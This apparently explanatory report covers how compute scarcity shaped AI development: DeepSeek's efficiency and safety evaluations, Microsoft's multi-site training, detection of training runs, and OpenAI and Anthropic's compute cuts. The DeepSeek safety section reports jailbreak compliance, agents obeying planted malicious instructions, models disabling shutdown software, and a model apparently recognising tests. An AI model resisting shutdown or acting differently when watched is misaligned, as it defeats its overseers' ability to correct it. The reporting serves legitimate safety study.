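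But developers with far more chips use similar methods. In its report, DeepSeek credits earlier work on shrinking the cache, including grouped-query attention, which came from Google, and YOCO, which Microsoft researchers helped develop. Its four-bit cache format follows one from Nvidia. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, is a mixture of experts that stores most of its parameters in about four bits each and uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. The largest American developers publish little about the design of their main models, so outsiders can't tell how extensively they use these methods.

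DeepSeek has clearly found some savings. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Price is an imperfect guide to how much computing a model uses, but the result makes it hard to argue that only scarcity produces efficient models.

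Every developer benefits from cheaper inference, and memory is scarce outside China too. Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its next flagship chip because of cost and supply. The shortage in China probably pushed DeepSeek to adopt these methods sooner and take them further, but most would have spread anyway.

Efficiency hasn't fully made up for the chip shortage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro model trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the model's overall lag behind the leading American models at about eight months.

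### Where the savings went

Reducing the energy used per token lowers total energy use only if people don't use many more tokens. Economists call the extra use a rebound. If the energy per token falls by half and the number of tokens triples, total energy use rises by 50%.

DeepSeek used part of its savings to make its model larger. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, the model it replaced. It uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion for both. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said the new model let it serve more users at lower cost. It cut its prices and said the new design would scale to larger models.

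The company also moved requests for V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, to V4.1-Flash. That cut the computation for each of those requests by at least two-thirds, again not counting the computation for attention.

Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that an October version of V4.1-Flash handled about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. If the servers averaged 20% of their full computing rate, as Smith and colleagues assume for inference, that traffic would need roughly 2,000 to 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 5 to 10 MW at Horinger's efficiency. This rough estimate leaves out attention computation and the savings from reusing caches, but it suggests that an efficient model can serve this much traffic from a small part of one data center.

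DeepSeek hasn't published its total energy use, so nobody outside the company can measure the rebound directly. But there is good reason to expect a large one, because a developer that is short of chips will usually keep them all busy. A more efficient model then produces more tokens from the same chips and saves little electricity. DeepSeek also charges half price outside peak hours, which encourages customers to use chips that would otherwise be idle. This gets more work out of scarce hardware but raises its total energy use.

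### Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

The 2025 CAISI evaluation tested models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their tasks.

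DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to evaluate the August 2026 version of V4-Pro and agreed not to change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version substantially safer than the April version. Its dangerous abilities were also weaker than those of the best models in all five areas tested, including cyberattacks and biological risks.

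Much of the protection came from guardrails, the runtime safeguards around the model. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defenses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognize the shutdown tests as tests, so it may behave differently in real use.

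The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on the October version of V4.1-Flash. Reuters reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. But after a warning that it would soon be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

None of these evaluations identifies a lack of compute as the cause, and several findings suggest it wasn't. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown takes almost no computing, yet it nearly eliminated the problem in Fangcun AI's test. DeepSeek also made V4-Pro much safer in four months while still short of chips. It had enough compute to expand the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that gave V4.1-Flash its skills as an agent, too. DeepSeek hasn't said how much of that training went to safety, but because it could expand training for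 agent skills, it had some choice about how much safety training to do.

Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese developers could help separate the explanations. Concordia AI also tested models from Z.AI and Moonshot AI, which face the same export controls. V4-Pro was clearly worse than the other models at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics, but with guardrails it was at least as safe overall as comparable open-weight models. A shared chip shortage can't easily explain such differences, though the companies may have different amounts of compute.

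The shortage might still have reduced DeepSeek's safety work. The tables of contents in its V4 and V4.1-Flash technical reports list no section on safety, but the company may have run tests that the reports don't describe. To find out, outsiders would need to know how DeepSeek divided its compute and whether safety's share changed when chips became scarcer. The evidence for company culture or government policy as the main cause is just as weak.

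### Models outside their developer's control

DeepSeek can screen requests, look for patterns of misuse and block accounts only when it runs a model on its own servers. But it offers V4.1-Flash for download under a license that lets users modify it, and the download page includes instructions for running the model on their own machines. Those users can leave out the guardrails that made a large difference in Concordia AI's tests, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If DeepSeek later finds a flaw, it can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

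Efficiency makes this more important because it lowers the cost of running a capable model privately. Seven H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, could hold the main network of V4.1-Flash at one byte per parameter. A standard server has eight and would draw about 12 kilowatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That is far too little to require waiting in a queue for a grid connection, and a government that monitored only large data centers would miss such a server.

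Chip scarcity may also give developers a reason to publish their models. A company that can't buy enough chips to serve the whole world can let other companies run its models on their own chips. That would link the shortage to weaker oversight more directly than anything in the safety tests, but the evidence is circumstantial. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that most leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet American companies with many more chips have published some models too. DeepSeek may also publish its models to gain publicity, get outside improvements to its software or spread the use of Chinese technology.

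Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers can study the model's internal computations without the developer's permission, and a company that hosts the model can add its own guardrails. Those benefits depend on what each host chooses to do. For now, the model's abilities limit the danger. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. If efficient open-weight models gain that ability, safeguards on the developer's servers won't protect against the people most likely to misuse it.

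## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and training spread over many places

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can build in several and train a single model across all of them. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to work this way. A dedicated fiber network links the first two, which are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* OpenAI trains frontier models on the Fairwater supercomputers.

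In Atlanta, Microsoft also left out most of the backup power that a data center normally has, which mainly puts its own uptime at risk. Spreading training over many places could affect everyone else more, because governments may find it harder to track who can train a frontier model.

### What Microsoft left out

A conventional data center has several layers of protection against power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once. According to the online guide *Facility Requirements for AI Data Centers*, they typically last 10 to 15 minutes at full load, which gives diesel or gas generators time to start. Many servers also have two power cords on separate circuits, so a failed transformer doesn't shut them down.

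According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the AI chips in Atlanta have none of these. Microsoft chose a site with very reliable grid power and describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means power is available 99.99% of the time, allowing about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows almost nine hours. Microsoft gives lower cost and faster construction as its reasons.

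Opening sooner is probably worth more than the lost uptime. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $550,000 an hour, so even nine hours of outages a year would waste only about $5 million, while opening a week earlier would save about $93 million.

But the average doesn't reflect the danger of a rare, long outage. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes a 2023 incident in which two substation transformers overheated and took three months to restore. Redundant feeds kept Meta's servers running, but three idle months at a site as expensive as Atlanta would waste $1.2 billion.

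Meta has taken a similar risk to build faster. It puts some servers in tent-like structures that depend on a single power feed. When a region runs short of power, Meta shuts these structures down before its older buildings. Google, by contrast, keeps a battery at the bottom of every rack of its own AI chips, according to slides by Gerber (2026).

Some Microsoft sites still have backup power. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) show generators beside the first building at the Wisconsin site. Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Data Center to Use Renewable Diesel* reports that the state approved 79 generators for two Microsoft data centers in Mount Pleasant.

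*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that the rapid power swings of AI workloads also make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. In Atlanta, Microsoft smooths these swings by limiting the chips' power, storing energy on site and, during lulls, running extra computations that use electricity only to keep demand steady.

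### Why training can stop and restart

When a developer restarts training from its last save, or checkpoint, it has to repeat whatever work came after it. Saving more often means repeating less, but each save takes time. If a save pauses training for *s* minutes, the developer saves every *T* minutes, and interruptions come every *M* minutes on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

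The second term has a 2 because an interruption falls, on average, halfway between saves. The loss is smallest when *T* equals the square root of 2*sM*. If a save takes half a minute and an interruption occurs every five hours, the developer should save about every 17 minutes and will lose about 6% of the time, plus the time needed to restart.

Most of those interruptions come from broken hardware. A failure every five hours comes to about 146 a month, so one power cut a month would add less than 1%. Larger clusters break down more often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, simulates chips that each fail once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption. At that rate, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes. A developer prepared for failures this frequent can also handle an occasional power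 cut.

Checkpoints help only if they survive the outage, so a careful developer keeps copies at another site. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion in which data center operators warned that losing a whole site could mean restarting training from the beginning. The operators also agreed that reliability matters more once customers are using the model. Microsoft designed Fairwater for a range of AI work, and any live traffic at Atlanta would need another site to take over during an outage.

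### Backup power and checks on a model's errors

"Redundancy" can refer to backup generators or to duplicate checks on a model, such as a second classifier that screens its answers or a person who approves an agent's actions. Generators keep a site running, while duplicate checks protect people from the model's mistakes. A developer can return to a checkpoint if a training site loses power, but can't take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read.

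Microsoft's decision to leave out backup generators in Atlanta is poor evidence that AI companies will drop safety checks next. Microsoft pays for most of the downtime itself, and the reliable grid connection and checkpoints were good substitutes for backup power. A developer that removed a safety check would often have no such substitute, and other people would bear much of the harm. Whether it keeps the check depends on the law, its customers and its own commitments, and Microsoft's decision changed none of these.

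If a safeguard runs on different servers from the model, a power cut could still take down only the safeguard's servers, and the model could keep answering without it. The operator can prevent this by making the service refuse requests whenever the safeguard is unavailable, though this reduces uptime somewhat.

### How one model trains in several places

The usual way to split training across sites is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and the developer divides each batch of training data among the sites. Each site uses its share to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to fit that data better. The sites exchange and average their gradients, then all make the same update and start on the next batch.

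This can happen hundreds of thousands of times in a training run, so slow links between the sites would leave many chips idle. Microsoft has put 120,000 miles of fiber into its AI network to avoid this.

Other companies have also trained models across data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published how far apart its data centers were. Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

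According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the availability of land and power made it "at this point necessary" to spread training over multiple sites. That is probably true of Microsoft's plans, but the two sites combined aren't yet too big for one location. Epoch AI estimates that their computers can draw 636 MW in Atlanta and 369 MW in Wisconsin, or about 1 GW together. It puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW on one site, though xAI needed its disputed turbines to get there so quickly. Microsoft seems to have been limited by how much grid power it could get at one site in the time it had.

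### A 10 GW training run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers training across a much larger hypothetical network, with data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US and 4,800 km of fiber connecting them. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together they could supply 10 GW, enough for about 3.7 million Blackwell chips. In 100 days, these chips could do 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, about 100 times as many as were used to train xAI's Grok 4.

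The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Beyond a certain batch size, adding more data to each batch helps very little. Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens for this run, so the model needs about 1.8 million updates. Fitting them into 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. If exchanging gradients between sites can add at most 5% to the training time, the sites have about a quarter of a second per update for the exchange.

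Distance uses up little of that time. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. Most of the time goes to sending the data. Each link has to carry one number per parameter, and 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each make 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. With a connection of 6 petabits per second (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits), the exchange takes:

$$t \approx 0.024 + \frac{1.15 \times 10^{15}}{6 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}$$

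That just fits. Even if the chips did nothing useful during the exchanges, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

The network's capacity of six petabits per second would be 30 times that of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

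The power supply is the weaker part of the design. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much capacity, and uses them only to show that the regions around them probably have spare power. Much of that power would be available only if the sites cut back at peak times, for about 85 hours a year by Norris and colleagues' estimate. If the cuts at the 23 sites never overlapped and each one stopped the whole run, the run would lose 22% of the year. Real cuts would be partial and would often coincide, and the developer could give a site with reduced power less data to process. Even so, a training method that lets the other sites continue during a cut would be valuable.

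### Synchronizing less often

Google researchers introduced such a method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before it contacts the others. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved. With *M* sites, the average change is:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m \right)$$

Here *θ*<sub>old</sub> is the set of parameters the sites last shared, and *θ<sub>m</sub>* is site *m*'s current set. DiLoCo treats this average as one large gradient. It updates the shared model with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, and sends the result back to every site.

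If the sites use DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges, they send about a five-hundredth as much data. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, they would synchronize every 40 minutes instead of every 4.8 seconds. Allowing 5% of that time for each exchange gives two minutes, so the links would need about 10 terabits per second. One pair of fibers could carry that, compared with about 120 pairs in the original design. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on a model anywhere near the size this design would train.

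The original DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, that removes the wait. A small coordinating program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. A site that has lost power can rejoin later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional method that can drop failed chips and continue.

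*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tried this outside a simulation, training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get without laying new fiber.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use computing capacity that is available for only part of the day. In one experiment, the researchers temporarily raised the number of groups of chips from 4 to 16 to imitate a day-night cycle. Training finished in 62% of the usual time with no loss of quality. A developer could do this to train on servers that are idle at night, or at sites where power is plentiful only at certain hours.

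Researchers disagree about how much DiLoCo reduces model quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites tests in which moving from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Making up for that loss would take about 50% more computation and electricity. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their newer method may be better, or their benchmarks may be too coarse to show the difference. In either case, spreading training across sites helps a developer find power but doesn't reduce the total amount needed.

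### Training over the ordinary internet

Volunteers and small companies use related methods to pool chips over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that without these methods, training a model with 671 billion parameters over home connections by plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when its developers published it in March 2026. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update more than 146-fold by sending only the largest changes, in very few bits (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. But each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out nearly all home users.

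Pluralis-8B avoided that requirement by splitting the model's layers among the participants, so that no machine had to hold all of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines took part over 40 days, most of them with consumer chips. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing as a conventional cluster.

The table compares these runs with an earlier one and with the 10 GW design. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because it also computes gradients.

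| Run | Connection | Active parameters | Tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | Dedicated fiber | 4 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

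Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI found the same gap between the largest training runs done over the internet and frontier runs. It also found that the computation used in internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

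Epoch AI doubts that they will. It compared today's networks with Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, and with the equipment behind Bitcoin, and concluded that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, that would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. At 20-fold growth a year, training compute would reach even the upper limit in less than three years, and the frontier would have advanced by then. The two 2026 runs in the table are no larger than the largest Epoch AI had counted in 2025, so growth may have slowed.

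### Why companies still want large sites

A company with its own data centers can spread training out much more easily, but Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single large campuses. Each long-distance link is another thing that can fail, and using many sites complicates the software and means dealing with permits, regulators and construction crews in many places. A single site is also the less risky choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, plus some that need constant communication and work only within one site.

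Companies have reason to spread training over many sites mostly because of power. According to Epoch AI, requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and few American transmission lines can deliver several gigawatts to one place. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to link sites only when they have no better option. It thinks they will prefer linked sites for clusters above 10 GW.

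So far, Microsoft is both linking Fairwater sites in different states and expanding the Wisconsin campus. Epoch AI projects that the computers in Wisconsin will draw almost 2.3 GW in 2028, which would be nearly twice the current size of Colossus 2.

### Finding the compute

Governments that want to regulate frontier training need to know who can do it, and large data centers make this fairly easy to find out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database of these sites, built from permits and satellite measurements like those at Horinger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images to help verify future international agreements on AI.

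Power use leaves a record too, in requests for grid connections and in PJM's registry of users of 50 MW or more.

Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. The world's AI chips could already have drawn about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so probably at least a third of AI computing is at sites Epoch AI doesn't track.

Kryś and colleagues worry that spreading training over many places will make it harder to detect. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough computing to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if distributed training keeps growing.

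Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think these fears are overstated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even counting all their locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information about their largest customers. According to the article, the sites would still be too big to hide, and connecting them would take large, visible fiber projects.

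Heim and Pilz have the better argument at frontier scale. The smallest site in the 10 GW design has 300 MW, slightly more than Horinger, and Epoch AI could measure Horinger from space. The point about fiber is weaker, since DiLoCo could work with far less fiber and Google's four-region run needed no special network.

Training runs of a size that was recently at the frontier would be harder to detect. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 100 MW for 100 days, or 1% of the 10 GW cluster's power. If it were split among enough sites, it would be hard to spot in satellite images, and each site could fall below PJM's threshold. The run would still need about $1.5 billion worth of servers, so chip sales records would be a better way to find it than satellite images. As chips improve, the same run will need fewer chips and less power.

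If a government needs to stop a training run, who owns the sites matters more than how many there are. Microsoft controls every site in its network, so one order to the company could halt them all. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network of volunteers with no central coordinator might leave nobody to give the order to. They also see a benefit in such networks, which could keep a few companies from controlling AI, and note that no training network was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025.

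Reinforcement learning could make training harder to detect. The model makes many attempts at a task, and separate machines can generate these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need to communicate much less. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines this way over the internet. If developers put a growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, more of that work could move to small sites that are unlikely to appear in satellite images or grid records.

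## What OpenAI and Anthropic cut when computing ran short

When a developer can't get more compute quickly, it has to decide which customers, products and research projects get less, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to do. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI turned down a safety team's requests for chips after publicly promising a large share of its compute to the problem that team worked on. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited how much customers could use its Claude models after demand outgrew its servers. OpenAI closed a video app the same spring.

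### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that during those four years it would devote to the problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". The plan depended on compute because the team intended to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a huge scale.

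OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a half-dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between quarterly reviews of their team's compute budget, but the sources said executives routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

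Five of the sources told Kahn that the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and afterwards stopped directing the team, which left it without its best advocate for getting compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1 to 2% of the company's compute, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Tech Brew gives the same figure but takes it from the same investigation. Some of The New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the magazine's report and Kahn's may not be fully independent.

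OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions in 2024, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said safety work had to keep up with each new model, and put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. In 2026 OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it had reserved its better hardware for profitable work. thezvi quotes no reply to the 1–2% figure. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

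OpenAI was also losing safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

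The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's compute was growing fast. If the total triples every year, a fixed amount that starts as a share *p* of the total will have shrunk after *t* years to:

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{p}{3^{t}}$$

The table shows what share of OpenAI's total compute each version of the pledge would have provided, assuming the total tripled each year. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute that starts as 20% of the total falls to 20/9, or about 2.2%, after two years. Tripling roughly matches Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the electrical power of OpenAI's fleet grew in 2024 and 2025. The fleet's computing power grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate the share would be 1.25% after two years.

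| How OpenAI might have spread the 20% | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20% | 8% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A team preparing for superintelligence would want to study the newest models, which need more compute each year. A fixed amount of compute would allow only the same experiments in 2026 as in 2023, so the team's share of total compute matters.

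The vagueness gives OpenAI a possible defense. If its compute had grown about 2.6-fold by May 2024, 1–2% of the new total would equal 3–5% of the 2023 amount, which is far below 20% but close to 5% a year. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem, not only to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count their work too. But "secured" might include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger.

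Murati's reported answer fits poorly with this defense, because an executive who thought the company was on schedule would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic. Nothing in the announcement indicated that the share might start at 1%, either. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that researchers took it as a promise of substantial resources.

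### The cuts of spring 2026

Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year by early April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. In late March, some of its heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes.

The table lists the main reductions. It draws on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*.

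| Date in 2026 | What the company reduced | Its stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Long delays that made the program seem frozen | Anthropic restored it on April 7 |
| March 24 | Sora, OpenAI's video app | A new focus on coding and business users | OpenAI closed the app |
| March 26 | Old reasoning in Claude Code sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting reasoning until April 10 |
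| Late March | Subscribers' use of Claude at peak hours | High demand | Anthropic removed the Claude Code reduction for Pro and Max on May 6 |
| April | Access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model | Security risks from its hacking ability | Only selected organizations got access |
| April 16 | The length of Claude Code's answers | A new model that wrote too much | Anthropic reversed the change on April 20 |
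| Late April | Claude Code on the $20 monthly plan, for about 2% of new sign-ups | A test, because usage patterns had changed | Anthropic left most sign-ups unaffected |

Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions, and moved business customers to usage-based pricing. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) links the new pricing and the usage limits to the company's trouble meeting demand.

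None of these changes removed a safety check, but some may have made Claude's work less reliable. The head of one security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. But another company, Veracode, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, almost the same as the older Opus 4.1 at 51%. Because Veracode compared different models, its result can't show the effect of the lower reasoning setting.

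### Which cuts came from the shortage

Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and that compute was a constraint across the industry. For most of the other changes, outsiders have inferred that the shortage was the cause.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code to save compute. The company denied this and, in a postmortem on April 23, traced the complaints to the three Claude Code changes of March 4, March 26 and April 16. It said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected.

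The March 26 bug supports Anthropic's account. It deleted reasoning on every turn, which stopped Claude Code from reusing some of its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their limits faster than expected. A company trying to save compute wouldn't have wanted this bug, although the original change was meant to make restarting an old session cheaper.

The lower reasoning setting is harder to judge. A model that reasons for longer writes more tokens and uses more compute. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic lowered the setting because users had complained about how many tokens Claude consumed. Those tokens used up customers' allowances and Anthropic's server time, so the change would have helped both customers and the company. The newsletter writer Gergely points out in *The Pulse*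 that it conveniently reduced the load on a company that had struggled with capacity for months.

The timing suggests that saving compute wasn't Anthropic's overriding aim. The company restored high effort on April 7, a month before it announced new capacity from SpaceX, and it set the default effort even higher when it released Opus 4.7.

OpenAI had several reasons to close Sora. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. Axios describes Sora as energy-intensive and unprofitable, and presents saving compute as part of the motive. Sora had also drawn complaints about deepfakes and unauthorized videos of public figures. Closing it saved compute and removed a source of harm, so it would be a poor example of a company sacrificing safety because computing ran short.

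Anthropic's reasons for limiting the release of Mythos are similarly unclear. The company said it was guarding against misuse of the model's hacking ability. Some observers wondered whether it lacked the compute to offer such a large model widely. Both explanations could be true, because a limited release also uses fewer servers.

### What Colossus 1 restored

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. xAI had by then merged with SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the new capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within a month.

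The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models. It also stopped lowering Claude Code limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic directly linked these changes to the extra compute in its announcement, which is good evidence that a compute shortage had caused the earlier limits. Doubling the limits doesn't necessarily mean that its capacity doubled, because many subscribers don't reach them.

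Anthropic also had outages. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the company's core services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime a year. More chips can fix outages caused by overload, but not those caused by faulty software.

Colossus 1 was already running. Anthropic had deals for much more capacity, but it would take longer to arrive. Amazon had agreed to provide up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026. Another 5 GW from Google and the chip company Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027.

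### Electricity, chips or planning

The immediate cause of Anthropic's shortage seems to have been that it planned for too little growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on May 6 that the company had "originally planned for 10x growth" but had seen closer to 80-fold growth in revenue and usage. He didn't specify the period, but he may have meant an annual rate. Growth from $9 billion to $30 billion in a little over three months would come to roughly 80- or 90-fold if it continued for a year.

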